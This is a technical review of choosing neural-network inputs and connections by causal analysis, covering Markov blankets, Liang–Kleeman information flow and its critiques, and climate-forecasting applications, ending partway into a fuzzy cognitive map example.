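# Choosing the inputs and connections of neural networks by causal analysis

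## What causal selection is and where it enters a neural network

Causal predictor selection means choosing a model's inputs by estimating which variables cause the target, the quantity the model predicts. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, on the connections between layers of simple computing units. Training changes the weights until the network's predictions for a set of examples come close to the known answers. Researchers apply causal selection to neural networks because training can use any input that lowers the error, whether that input causes the target, results from it or merely accompanies it.

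A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input and the target that does not come from the input causing the target. Relying on one is harmless while conditions stay the same, but the link can vanish when they change. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out that the number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate. Changing the stork population, however, would not change the number of births. Causal selection is a proposed remedy that first estimates which variables cause which, and then keeps only the causal inputs, removes the non-causal connections, or wires the whole network according to the causal relations.

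### A spurious correlation in a climate model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes too wide to resolve individual clouds, so they need a formula for how clouds heat and dry the air in each column of boxes. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, used a neural network as that formula. They trained it on 80 days of a simulation with a 4 km grid, averaged over boxes 160 km wide. The network used the temperature and humidity at each height, the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight to predict heating and moistening at each height. When they connected it to a coarse atmospheric model, so that its output at one time step altered its inputs at the next, the simulation crashed within a few days.

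To find out why, they computed how much a small change in each input changed each output. Adding one gram of water per kilogram of air near 200 millibars, more than 10 km up, made the network predict over 10 grams per kilogram per day of drying at every lower level, which makes no physical sense. When another researcher directly perturbed a cloud simulation, heating at a given height depended mainly on the air below it, as expected of clouds that grow upwards.

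Convection, the rise of warm, moist air, explains this. It makes rain and also carries water into the upper air. Moisture lasts only about three hours there, so high humidity aloft almost always means that convection is under way. This made it a very good predictor of rainfall in the training data. In the coupled simulation, a small chance excess of moisture aloft raised the predicted rain and heating. The heating strengthened the updraught, which brought up more moisture, and this feedback eventually produced violent storms the size of one grid box.

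Brenowitz and Bretherton fixed the instability by removing upper-air humidity and temperature from the inputs. The model then ran for up to 100 days without blowing up, but it still drifted, and the tropical overturning circulation lost about half its strength within ten days. They described the removal as "a rather crude human intervention" and called for automatic ways to discover the true causal relationships. Their result is good evidence that a few non-causal inputs can destabilize a simulation, but it doesn't show that an algorithm would have picked out the same inputs, since people who knew how clouds work chose them.

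### Causes, graphs and interventions

Causal theory defines causation in terms of interventions, which force a variable to a value from outside. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to some value gives Y a different distribution from setting X to another. Setting X to x is written do(X := x). Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that it has that value. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, seeing people with open umbrellas suggests that it is raining, but closing the umbrellas does not stop the rain.

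A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly causes, and usually no loops. Where an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. "Directly" is relative to the variables under study, because a newly measured intermediate step can turn a parent into a more distant ancestor. A confounder is a variable that causes two others and so makes them correlated. In the climate case, much simplified, convection is the confounder:

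moisture aloft ← convection → rain

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, of the form X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i). Here PA_i stands for the parents of X_i, and U_i is a noise term for everything unmeasured. With C for convection, M for moisture aloft and R for rain, the equations are

C := f_C(U_C), M := f_M(C, U_M), R := f_R(C, U_R).

Setting M by intervention replaces its equation with a constant and deletes the arrow from C to M. The equation for R does not contain M, so the rain does not change. Without an intervention on M, however, M and R remain correlated. *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections* (Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three-variable graph to explain why networks fail in new climates, but it calls the moisture the "confounder", a term that usually refers to the common cause.

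Researchers can rarely intervene on the atmosphere, so most methods look for evidence of the graph in passively recorded data. The main evidence is conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, X carries no further information about Y. In the graph above, M and R are conditionally independent given C, so among moments with equally strong convection, knowing the moisture aloft doesn't help predict the rain. If conditioning on another variable removes a correlation, the correlation is not a direct causal link.

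Inferring a causal graph from data requires assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Faithfulness rules out independences that arise by coincidence, such as when two effects cancel exactly. Causal sufficiency requires that every common cause of two or more measured variables is also measured, which is often hard to meet. For example, convection was not an input to Brenowitz and Bretherton's network, so the temperature and humidity of the lower air had to serve as a proxy for it. If the proxy is imperfect, moisture aloft still carries some information about rain, and a conditional independence test may keep that moisture as an input.

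### The Markov blanket and the parents

The best input set for pure prediction is the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents (often called spouses). *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with lung cancer. Smoking and genetics are the parents, and coughing and fatigue are the children. Allergy is also in the blanket because it too causes coughing. Allergy and lung cancer are unrelated in the general population, but in a patient who coughs, an allergy is another possible explanation for the cough and makes cancer less likely. Yellow fingers are not in the blanket because they correlate with cancer only through smoking, so a doctor who already knows that the patient smokes learns nothing more about cancer from them.

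Given the blanket, no other variable helps to predict the target. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025) writes this as P(Y | X) = P(Y | X_MB), where X is the full set of inputs and X_MB the blanket. Under faithfulness, Yu and colleagues add, the blanket is also the smallest set with the greatest predictive power. (Strictly, they call the smallest such set the Markov boundary, since the set of all other variables satisfies the definition of a blanket as well.)

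That result concerns one fixed distribution. A domain is a setting from which data come, such as a region, a hospital or a climate, and each domain has its own distribution. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, give the example of a model that predicts heart disease in patients admitted to Manchester hospitals, and that doctors then want to use on people who visit a general practice. What happens to the blanket in such a move follows from Bayes' rule. For a target Y with parents PA, one child K and one spouse S,

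P(Y | PA, K, S) ∝ P(Y | PA) · P(K | Y, S).

The factor P(Y | PA) describes how the target arises from its causes, and P(K | Y, S) describes how the child arises. Suppose that patients in the new domain take cough medicine before they see the doctor. The medicine changes how coughing arises, P(K | Y, S), but not how cancer depends on smoking and genes, P(Y | PA). A model fitted in the old domain that uses coughing as an input will therefore classify patients as healthy when the medicine has only suppressed their cough.

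This is why many researchers propose using only the target's parents, meaning its direct causes, when conditions are going to shift. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the principle that the target's distribution, given all its direct causes, stays the same under interventions on other variables. This is no longer guaranteed if an intervention acts on the target itself or if some direct causes are missing.

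Restricting a model's inputs to the causal parents of its target can discard a lot of predictive information. A diagnosis made this way, for example, would ignore symptoms, because they are effects of the disease. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which a non-causal model had the lower error on data like its training data, but a causally constrained model had the lower error once the correlations among the inputs changed. Which kind of model predicts better in a new domain depends on how much that domain differs from the training data, and in which variables.

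Papers are often careless about which of the two sets they mean. Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, define causal feature selection as the search for the Markov blanket, so they count a child of the target as a "causal feature". Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), call the same variable anti-causal and leave it out of their causal set. Yu and colleagues use smoking as an example to argue that causal features are robust, but the algorithms they review mostly return coughing as well, to which the argument does not apply. The ambiguity matters less in forecasting, because the effects of, for example, tomorrow's electricity demand have not happened yet. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) notes that for time series the relevant blanket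 narrows to the direct parents available when the model makes its forecast.

### Three points of entry

Researchers can use causal analysis to choose a network's inputs, connections or architecture. They choose the inputs before training. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues worked on a climate problem much like Brenowitz and Bretherton's, with 94 candidate inputs and a separate network for each of 65 outputs. For each output, they removed the inputs that their tests found conditionally independent of it, which left 48 on average, and then trained the network as usual. Liang, Chen and Zhang (2024) refer to this approach in *Quantitative causality, causality-guided scientific discovery, and causal machine learning* as "predictor choosing or sparsity identification" before deep learning.

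Connections can be removed during or after training. Removing connections or units from a network is called pruning, and it is usually done to make the model smaller or faster, but causal pruning is done to remove spurious links. For instance, *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations* (2024) presents a masking framework that removes non-physical connections from a climate network.

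The word "cause" is harder to apply further inside the network. Humidity is a quantity in the world, but a unit in a middle layer usually corresponds to nothing anyone has measured. One can still set a unit to a chosen value and see how the network's output changes. Moraffah and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, the expected output under do(x_i = α) minus a baseline, but it captures causation only within the network. Moisture high in the atmosphere had a very large causal effect on the output of Brenowitz and Bretherton's network, so a pruning rule that kept whatever moved the output most would have kept the input that caused the crash.

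The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections that the designer fixes before training. *Structure by Architecture* (2020) states that if the causal graph were known, the designer could match the network's topology to it, with one connection for each arrow and no others. The designer would then need to know much more than which inputs to use, namely the relations among all the variables, including those far from the target. Liang and colleagues nevertheless consider constructing causal networks "more essential" than choosing predictors.

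### Causal and merely sparse

All these procedures tend to leave a sparse model, one in which many possible links are absent. Sparsity identification is the task of deciding, before or during fitting, which links or terms of a model are exactly zero. A causal estimate is one way to decide. The ordinary way is a penalty on the weights, as in the lasso, a form of linear regression that minimises

Σ_n (y_n − Σ_j w_j x_nj)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

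The sum over n is the prediction error over the examples, and λ is the penalty for each unit of weight. An input keeps a non-zero weight only if it reduces the error by enough to offset its penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to causes. If measurements of the true cause are noisy and a by-product of that cause is easy to measure precisely, the lasso may well keep the by-product and drop the cause.

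Sparse selection and causal selection are still related. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that some sparse selection algorithms are approximate searches for the target's Markov blanket. They find the direct causes only under further assumptions, such as faithfulness. A sparsity penalty therefore removes many useless inputs, but nothing in it excludes a child of the target, and with finite data and strongly correlated inputs it can also keep mere proxies.

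When Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues tried the lasso on their climate data, it kept links from the stratosphere to heating and moistening near the ground, which they regard as clearly spurious. Networks using the lasso's inputs were still about as accurate in general as the reference network with all 94, so test accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), human annotators also found patterns they judged spurious in image classifiers with a sparse final layer, though a smaller share than in the dense versions. A causal set can also be large. Half of the climate inputs passed the causal tests, and a target with many causes would keep many inputs.

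### Two promises, and who disputes them

Proponents say that causal selection makes networks easier to interpret and more accurate in new domains. Smoking causes lung cancer, so a prediction based on smoking comes with a reason that a prediction based on yellow fingers lacks, though that reason may not describe what the network computes. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) pursues generalisation by looking for a set of inputs whose loss has a low average and a low variance across environments. An input could meet this standard without causing the target if the link between them happened to be stable.

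Liang and colleagues expect both benefits from information flow, a measure of how much one part of a dynamical system changes the uncertainty about another. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues report that causal selection made their networks more physically sensible but did not substantially improve generalisation to other climates, and that causal and non-causal networks alike did poorly in a climate 4 °C warmer. Peters and colleagues use differences between domains to infer the causes. In medicine, Ploddi and colleagues list selection by Markov blanket among the methods for carrying a clinical model to new populations, but remark that developers rarely use such methods.

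Nastl and Hardt provide the main evidence for keeping every predictive feature. In 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, models with all available features were more accurate than models with only causal features, in both the training domain and the new one. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many of the non-causal features in those tasks were stable across domains, while several of the causal ones were not. It concludes that the experiments do not test the theory of causal generalisation, because the theory's assumptions failed in those tasks.

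## Choosing predictors by Liang–Kleeman information flow

Liang–Kleeman information flow, which X. San Liang and Kleeman proposed in 2005, is the rate at which one component of a dynamical system changes the entropy, or uncertainty, of another. Liang, who studies the dynamics of the atmosphere and ocean, holds that causation is a physical quantity that follows from the equations governing a system. If so, a researcher can measure how strongly each candidate input drives the target before training any network, and give the network only the inputs that drive the target.

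Granger causality tests whether the past of one series improves prediction of another beyond what that other's own past allows. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series reduces uncertainty about the next value of another, given that other's own past. Researchers proposed these older measures first, then checked on examples whether they gave zero where no causal link existed. Liang (2015), in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, wants a measure that can be proved to give zero in that case. He points out that Granger's test can find false links when a variable is missing from the data, when the samples are too far apart in time or when the measurements are noisy. Transfer entropy, which he treats as equivalent to Granger causality up to a factor of two, often fails to recover causation that runs one way only. Missing variables and samples too far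 apart in time also affect his own estimator.

### From equations of motion to a rate of flow

The theory starts from a system of d variables that change continuously in time:

dX/dt = F(X, t) + B(X, t) · (white noise).

X = (X1, …, Xd) is the state of the system, for example the temperatures at d places. F gives the direction and speed at which the state would move without noise. The white noise represents random pushes that are independent of earlier ones, and the matrix B sets their strength.

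Because of the noise, and because nobody knows the starting state exactly, each variable has a probability distribution that changes over time. The entropy H1 measures how spread out the distribution of X1 is. Liang defines the information flow from X2 to X1 as the rate at which H1 changes, minus the rate at which it would change if X2 were frozen at its present value:

T(2→1) = dH1/dt − dH1(without X2)/dt.

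Information flow is measured in nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) per unit of time. According to *Causality between time series* (2014), a positive flow means that X2 makes X1 more uncertain, and a negative flow means that X2 makes X1 more predictable. The absolute value of the flow is the strength of the causal link.

For a system of two variables, the definition leads to

T(2→1) = −E[(1/ρ1) ∂(F1ρ1)/∂x1] + ½ E[(1/ρ1) ∂²(g11ρ1)/∂x1²],

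where E is the average over the joint distribution, ρ1 is the probability density of X1, F1 is the part of F that moves X1, and g11 is the strength of the noise acting on X1. With more variables, the formula also integrates over the remaining ones.

Liang's central theorem, the principle of nil causality, is that T(2→1) = 0 if neither F1 nor g11 depends on X2. The proof is short in the two-variable case. Under this condition, F1 and g11 are functions of x1 alone, so averaging over ρ1 cancels the factor 1/ρ1 and leaves the integrals of two derivatives over the whole range of x1. These integrals are zero because the density vanishes at both ends.

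The theorem guarantees that T(2→1) is zero if X2 has no influence on X1, but it does not guarantee the converse. Liang nevertheless defines X2 as a cause of X1 if and only if T(2→1) differs from zero.

How much this matters is easiest to see in a linear system, where F(X) = f + AX and the noise has constant strength. The entry a_ij of the matrix A gives the push that X_j exerts on X_i. Let σ_ii be the variance of X_i and σ_ij its covariance with X_j. The variables have a Gaussian distribution, so H1 = ½ log(2πe σ11), and H1 changes at the rate (dσ11/dt)/(2σ11). The variance itself obeys dσ11/dt = 2 Σ_j a1j σ1j + g11. Putting the two together gives

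dH1/dt = a11 + Σ_{j≠1} a1j σ1j/σ11 + g11/(2σ11).

The first term is the influence of X1 on itself, the last is the noise, and each term in the sum is the flow from one other variable. Hence

T(j→i) = a_ij σ_ij/σ_ii.

Correlation alone produces no flow, because the flow is zero when a_ij is zero, even if σ_ij is not. The flow is also zero when σ_ij is zero, whatever the value of a_ij. Liang concludes that causation implies correlation, but not the reverse, and presents this as settling a debate dating to the philosopher George Berkeley in 1710.

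The first half of that conclusion holds only because of the definition. Take two variables with independent noise of equal strength:

dX1/dt = −X1 + X2 + noise, dX2/dt = −X1 − X2 + noise.

An increase in X2 raises X1, while an increase in X1 lowers X2 equally strongly. In the steady state the two effects cancel and the covariance is exactly zero, so both flows are zero. Yet each variable causes the other by the interventional definition, because forcing either to a new value would change the other. Other methods rule out such exact cancellation by assuming faithfulness, and Liang's approach needs a similar assumption if zero flow is to mean no cause.

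Liang also proves that T(2→1) stays the same under any nonlinear transformation of the other variables X3, …, Xd, which he takes as a sign that it is an intrinsic property of nature. Other quantities also have a claim to that role. Dmitry Smirnov builds up 11 measures of directed coupling step by step within a single framework, including transfer entropy and the Liang–Kleeman flow, so deriving a measure from dynamics still leaves a choice about which effect to measure.

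### Estimating the flow from data

With real data the equations are unknown. Liang (2021), in *Normalized multivariate time series causality analysis and causal graph reconstruction*, assumes a linear model and fits it by maximum likelihood. For the flow from X2 to X1, one first computes the rate of change of X1 at each step, (X1(n+1) − X1(n))/Δt. One then regresses this on the values of all d series at step n. The coefficient of X2 is the estimate of a12, and multiplying it by the sample covariance C12 over the sample variance C11 gives the flow:

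T̂(2→1) = (1/det C) · Σ_j Δ2j C_j,d1 · C12/C11.

C is the covariance matrix of the series, Δ2j are its cofactors, and C_j,d1 is the covariance between X_j and the rate of change of X1. Everything before the last fraction is the regression coefficient written out in full. The formula uses only sample covariances, so it is quick to compute.

To test whether a flow differs from zero, Liang computes the standard error of the regression coefficient from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each parameter. He multiplies that error by |C12/C11| to get the standard error of the flow. A researcher choosing predictors keeps the candidates whose flow to the target is significant at a chosen level and trains the network on them.

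The estimate and its standard error both contain the factor C12/C11, which cancels when one is divided by the other, leaving the ordinary test of whether the regression coefficient is zero. This is in effect a linear Granger test with one lag and all the other series included. If the rule is to keep every significant input, Liang's method should therefore pick almost the same inputs as Granger's, although Liang presents it as an alternative. Information flow does add a different measure of how strong each link is.

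To make strengths comparable, Liang divides each flow by the sum of the absolute values of everything that changes the target's entropy:

Z = |influence of X1 on itself| + Σ_j |T(j→1)| + |noise term|, τ(2→1) = T(2→1)/Z.

The result lies between −1 and 1. It gives X2's share of all the influences on X1, including those that offset one another.

One of the main advantages claimed for the method is speed. On a laptop, Liang and colleagues computed all 30 × 29 = 870 relations among 30 series in less than a second, and they put the time for the Granger test in Matlab at more than 17 days. However, a one-lag linear Granger test with all series included requires the same 30 regressions as their method, so most of that gap must come from the software or its settings. Liang and colleagues don't give the length of the series or the number of lags.

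### An example with three series

A published simulation shows the method at its best. Three series follow the equations

X1(n+1) = 0.1 + 0.4 X1(n) − 0.8 X3(n) + e1(n+1),

X2(n+1) = 0.7 + 0.7 X3(n) − 0.8 X2(n) + e2(n+1),

X3(n+1) = 0.5 + 0.5 X3(n) + e3(n+1),

where the errors are independent and have variance 1. X3 is a confounder. It drives both other series, and there is no link between X1 and X2.

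The exact flows follow from the equations. The variance of X3 is 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.333. Multiplying the first equation by the third and averaging gives σ13 = 0.2 σ13 − 0.4 × 1.333, so σ13 = −0.667. The same method gives σ23 = 0.333, σ11 = 2.714, σ22 = 3.556 and σ12 = −0.545. The correlation between X1 and X2 is −0.545/√(2.714 × 3.556), or about −0.18. Selecting inputs by correlation would make X2 a candidate predictor of X1.

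The flows from X3 are

T(3→1) = (−0.8)(−0.667)/2.714 = 0.1965,

T(3→2) = (0.7)(0.333)/3.556 = 0.0656.

The other four flows are zero because their coefficients are zero. The simulation had 10,000 samples and gave these results:

| Link | Coefficient | Exact flow (nats per step) | Reported 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X3 → X1 | −0.8 | 0.1965 | 0.1975 to 0.2091 |
| X3 → X2 | 0.7 | 0.0656 | 0.0613 to 0.0657 |
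| the other four | 0 | 0 | all include zero |

The method finds both true links and no false ones, but the exact value of T(3→1) lies just outside its interval. The standard error treats the ratio C13/C11 as fixed and so omits its sampling variation, which here is the larger source of error. A correct interval would be more than twice as wide. The omission matters when ranking predictors by the size of their flow. It does not affect a test of whether a link exists, because if there is none, the error in the ratio multiplies a coefficient of zero.

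Ranking predictors by normalised flow can give very different results from ranking them by coefficient. X3 has nearly the same coefficient in the equations for X1 and X2, 0.8 and 0.7 in absolute value, but it accounts for about 20% of the influences on X1 and only 3% of those on X2. This is mainly because X2 reverses much of its own value at every step, which counts as a very strong influence on itself.

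The success also depends on having measured X3. If X3 is missing, the regression attributes part of its influence to the remaining series. The formula then gives a flow of about 0.025 from X1 to X2 and 0.009 from X2 to X1, and both would be clearly significant with 10,000 samples. Liang's theorems concern a system whose variables all appear in the equations, although *An overview of the quantitative causality analysis and causal graph reconstruction* (Liang, 2021) describes them as "promising toward a solution of the problem of latent confounding". A hidden confounder distorts the estimate just as it distorts Granger's test, so causal sufficiency is necessary here too.

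### Harder tests

Liang's own tests are more demanding. In one, five series form two loops and a sixth drives both, making seven links, not counting each series' influence on itself. With 10,000 steps the method recovered all seven and added none. It did so again when he made all the noise 100 times as strong. He offers this as proof of robustness, but in a linear system the change only makes every fluctuation 100 times as large. The covariances in the formula all grow by the same factor, so the flows do not change and the second test only repeats the first. He did not add measurement noise, which, unlike the noise that drives the system, would have been a real difficulty.

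A strong direct influence can have a very small flow if the two variables happen to have little covariance. In this test, the link from X1 to X2 has a coefficient of −0.5 but an estimated flow of only 0.01, while the link from X4 to X5 has a coefficient of 0.2 and a flow of 0.04. Keeping only the largest flows would therefore drop the stronger link first.

Liang tested the method on three Rössler oscillators, each a chaotic nonlinear system of three equations, connected so that the first drove the other two. Even when strong coupling had nearly synchronized them, the estimated flows ran from the first oscillator to the others, with no significant flow between the two it drove. Some flows that should have been zero were not, which Liang attributes to the linear assumption. Others have since tested the method on artificial systems, including Docquier (2024), who ran it alongside PCMCI, a causal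 discovery method for time series that removes links by repeated conditional independence tests.

### Causes that the estimator misses

The link with the flow of 0.01 is a mild case of a more general limit. Suppose that X2 is white noise, so that each value is independent of the one before, and that

X1(n+1) = 0.8 X2(n) + e(n+1).

With variances of 1 for X2 and e, the current value of X2 explains 39% of the variance of the next value of X1. X2 is the only cause of X1 apart from the error, and an excellent predictor. But X1(n) depends on X2(n−1), which is unrelated to X2(n). The covariance between the two series at the same step is zero, and therefore

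T(2→1) = 0.8 × 0/1.64 = 0.

Shifting X2 by a step doesn't help. The regression coefficient is non-zero only for X2(n), and the covariance with X1(n) is non-zero only for X2(n−1), so one of the two factors is always zero.

In a finite sample the covariance is never exactly zero. With 10,000 steps the estimated flow would typically be around 0.006, with a random sign. This flow would still be significant under Liang's test, because the standard error shrinks by the same factor as the estimate. Someone selecting inputs by significance would therefore keep X2, while selecting by size would discard it. This failure comes from applying a continuous-time formula to data in discrete steps. Liang has a more complicated formula for systems that move in steps, but the usual estimator does not use it. Inputs with a short memory compared with the sampling interval come close to this case.

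The linear assumption also makes the estimate miss some nonlinear influences. If X2 varies symmetrically around zero and X1 responds to its square, the linear regression coefficient is zero and so is the estimated flow. The definition of information flow covers such effects, and people often choose neural networks because they expect them. Selecting inputs with the linear estimate may therefore remove the ones that would have justified using a network. Liang acknowledges this limit and says the next step is to treat the fully nonlinear case.

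Goulet Coulombe and Göbel (2021), in *On Spurious Causality, CO2, and Global Temperature*, object to another of the estimator's assumptions, that the matrix B is diagonal, meaning that the random shocks to different variables are unrelated. Liang calls this assumption "quite reasonable" in practice. For yearly data, it implies that two variables do not affect each other within the same year and that no unmeasured shock hits both.

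One can check the assumption by testing whether the regression residuals of the two series are correlated. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel did this for a well-known application, a 2016 paper by Stips, Liang and others on what has driven global temperature since 1850. Five of the seven pairs they tested had significantly correlated residuals in the one-lag model behind the estimator. They also simulated four systems in which they knew which variable acted on the other within a time step. In all four, over a wide range of residual correlations, the estimator gave the same variable as the stronger cause regardless of which one acted within the step, so it had to be wrong in one of the two cases.

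Stips and co-authors had concluded that carbon dioxide drives recent warming and that the influence runs one way. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel reanalysed the data with a model that allows for effects within the year but requires the researcher to assume which variable acts first. Under either assumption, the total of all warming and cooling influences affected temperature more than temperature affected it. For the carbon dioxide series in the original paper, however, temperature appeared to be the stronger cause. They noticed that this series moves in jumps unlike those of any natural quantity, and when they used annual emissions instead, they found the expected direction, from emissions to temperature. The direction found by such methods can therefore depend on the choice of series and on an assumption that the data often contradict. These results don't cast doubt on greenhouse warming, which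 rests on physics.

### Forecasts of cyclones and drought

Liang and colleagues cite several forecasts as evidence that the method picks good predictors. The earliest is in a 2018 paper by Bai, Zhang and co-authors, including Liang, which used information flow to identify causal factors in the climate and forecast from them where and when tropical cyclones form over the Northwest Pacific. Liang and colleagues give no forecast error, test period or competing model for this work, and mention no replication by another group. Their account therefore shows that researchers have used the method to choose predictors, but not whether it improved the forecast.

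Liang and colleagues give more detail on the drought of 2022, when the middle and lower Yangtze dried out in summer and autumn and much of Poyang Lake, China's largest freshwater lake, turned to grassland. A team using the method had entered a national contest to predict monthly rainfall across China one month ahead. They report that the team predicted the drought "rather accurately" from July through October. The team's map for September shows the severe conditions around the lake.

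This kind of contest is a good test because nobody can tune a model to months that have not yet happened. But Liang and colleagues report no score or ranking against the other entries, and they do not compare the forecast with a baseline. A baseline is especially important here because the drought lasted four months. Once it had begun, a forecast that simply carried the previous month's dryness forward would also have been right for most of the period. The reported success covers one region in one year, and without the team's results for other months and places, readers cannot tell how often its forecasts were wrong.

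### El Niño Modoki from sunspots

El Niño Modoki, a form of El Niño that warms the central Pacific instead of the east, is hard to predict. *Long-lead Prediction of ENSO Modoki Index using Machine Learning algorithms* describes operational models with useful skill one season ahead in one case and four months ahead in another. *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022), which used a statistical model of the Pacific, found a significant gain in information about 20 months ahead for some central Pacific events. Most strikingly, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *El Niño Modoki can be mostly predicted more than 10 years ahead*, claim a lead of more than a decade using only the number of sunspots 22 to 50 years earlier.

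They began with what they call brute force, computing the information flow from each of many climate indices to the sea surface temperature at every grid point of the tropical Pacific and checking whether the resulting map looked like El Niño Modoki. Only sunspot numbers matched, and only at a delay of about 44 to 46 years. At other delays the flow was insignificant or formed the wrong pattern.

They then trained a small network to predict the monthly El Niño Modoki index. Its input was 336 monthly sunspot numbers, condensed into 25 principal components, which are weighted sums that keep most of the variation. The network had three hidden layers, with 8, 6 and 1 units. They used the data up to December 2002 for training and the years 2003 to 2007 for validation, and held out the data from January 2008 onward. They trained the network 10,000 times and kept the run with the lowest validation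 error. Over the next 12 years, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed index, and it predicted the strong event of 2009–10.

This result is less remarkable because the held-out years played a part in building the model. The search for an index and a delay used temperatures from 1980 to 2017, which included most of the test period. The group repeated the flow calculation with temperatures up to 2005 and still found the pattern, which answers part of this concern, but they had already chosen sunspots and a delay of 45 years. They also chose the range of delays, the number of components and the number of units that gave the lowest error, without saying which years they measured it over.

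Trying many indices and dozens of possible delays also makes it likely that some combination will produce a convincing map by chance, especially since sunspots and sea temperatures both vary slowly and 38 years contain only a few independent swings. The group found the flow significant at the 99% level when compared with artificial series that had similar fluctuations, but a test of the selected combination does not by itself account for all the others tried before it.

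Their main baseline was a linear regression on sunspot numbers. They did not consider its first version successful, and even the better version, which used the same 25 components, missed the event of 2009–10. The comparison shows that the network did better than a linear model, but it does not test the value of information flow, because both models used inputs selected by information flow. Attributing the network's success to that selection would require testing the same network with inputs chosen in some other way, or with an unrelated series that rises and falls as slowly as sunspots do.

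When the group left out one five-year block at a time between 1920 and 2020 and predicted it from the rest, the results were good after 1980 but poor before. The group suggests that the early observations may be unreliable, or that later data cannot be used to predict earlier events in an irreversible system. Another possible explanation is that the link holds only in the decades in which they found it.

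Their analysis of shorter periods supports the same conclusion. The 45-year pattern appeared in the 1960s, 1970s, 1990s and 2000s, but not in the 1950s or 1980s, and a different pattern replaced it in the 2010s. They conclude that the causality itself changes with time. Causality that changes with time is a weak basis for selecting inputs, because the reason for preferring causes to correlations was that causal links should hold when conditions change. Liang and colleagues also say they do not claim that the sun ultimately drives El Niño Modoki. But Liang defines any non-zero information flow as causal, so they would have to give up either the definition or the estimate.

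Nobody outside the group appears to have reproduced the ten-year forecast. In the nearest independent result, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found a significant positive correlation between sunspot numbers and El Niño Modoki in data from 1950 to 2016. This supports some connection with the sun, but it is not a forecast and does not test the 45-year delay. A more general reason for caution is the long history of premature conclusions about the sun and the climate, which RealClimate (2020), a website run by climate scientists, described when discussing a retracted paper on solar cycles.

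The group also published dated forecasts, which allow a cleaner test. Because the 45-year link had faded, they retrained the network on sunspot numbers from 10 to 43 years earlier, with data up to early 2020. The new model gave an index of −1.03 ± 0.30 for the winter of 2020–21, meaning a strong cooling of the central Pacific. A La Niña developed, but that winter was over before the paper appeared in September 2021. The first event they forecast for after publication was an El Niño Modoki in the winter of 2022–23, with an index of 0.67 ± 0.24, which they called likely. Instead, that winter brought the third La Niña in a row, and the central Pacific was colder than normal.

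## A network wired by information flow: the fuzzy cognitive map experiment

Researchers can also use information flow to decide which units of a network to connect. Liang and colleagues credit the first algorithm of this kind to Marios Tyrovolas, Liang himself and Chrysostomos Stylios, who published it in 2023. The three worked with a fuzzy cognitive map, a small recurrent network (one that feeds its outputs back in as inputs) in which every unit stands for a named quantity. In a map of a machine, for example, separate units stand for the torque, the wear on the tool and whether the machine has failed. Researchers can therefore compare every connection with a causal link in the world.

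### How the map computes

Each unit, or concept, has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1, and each link has a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight from concept j to concept i means that i rises when j rises, and a negative weight means that i falls. The classic update rule is

A_i(t+1) = f(Σ_{j≠i} A_j(t) w_ji),

where A_i(t) is the activation of concept i at step t, w_ji is the weight of the link from j to i, and f keeps the result within the allowed range. The measurements set the starting activations, and a computer applies the rule repeatedly until the activations stop changing.

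With the usual choice of f, an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, this rule has a serious flaw, because the map can make the same prediction for every machine, healthy or broken. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes a simulation of 10,000 random maps with 2 to 20 concepts, each started from 100 different states. With the sigmoid's default slope, each map settled into one final state regardless of where it started.

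Tyrovolas, Liang and Stylios therefore used a newer rule:

A(t+1) = φ · X/‖X‖ + (1 − φ) · A(0), with X = A(t)W.

Here A(t) is the list of all activations, W is the matrix of weights and ‖X‖ is the length of the vector X. The last term adds the starting values back at every step, so different measurements lead to different final states as long as φ is less than 1. The failure concept starts at 0, and the map predicts a failure if that concept's final activation passes a threshold.

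### Nine links out of 42

The team tested the method on one dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020). It has 10,000 rows of artificial data, one for each product that an imaginary machine works on. A row gives the product's quality (low, medium or high), the air temperature, the process temperature, the rotational speed, the torque, the tool wear and whether the machine failed. Because the data are artificial, the true causes of failure are known:

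- **Tool wear failure:** the tool reaches the end of its life, at a random point between 200 and 240 minutes of use, and fails before anyone replaces it.
- **Heat dissipation failure:** the air and process temperatures differ by less than 8.6 K while the speed is below 1,380 revolutions per minute.
- **Power failure:** torque times speed is below 3,500 W or above 9,000 W.
- **Overstrain failure:** tool wear times torque exceeds a limit that depends on the product's quality.
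- **Random failure:** any row has a 0.1% chance of failing.

Each of the six inputs appears in at least one rule, so all six are direct causes of failure.

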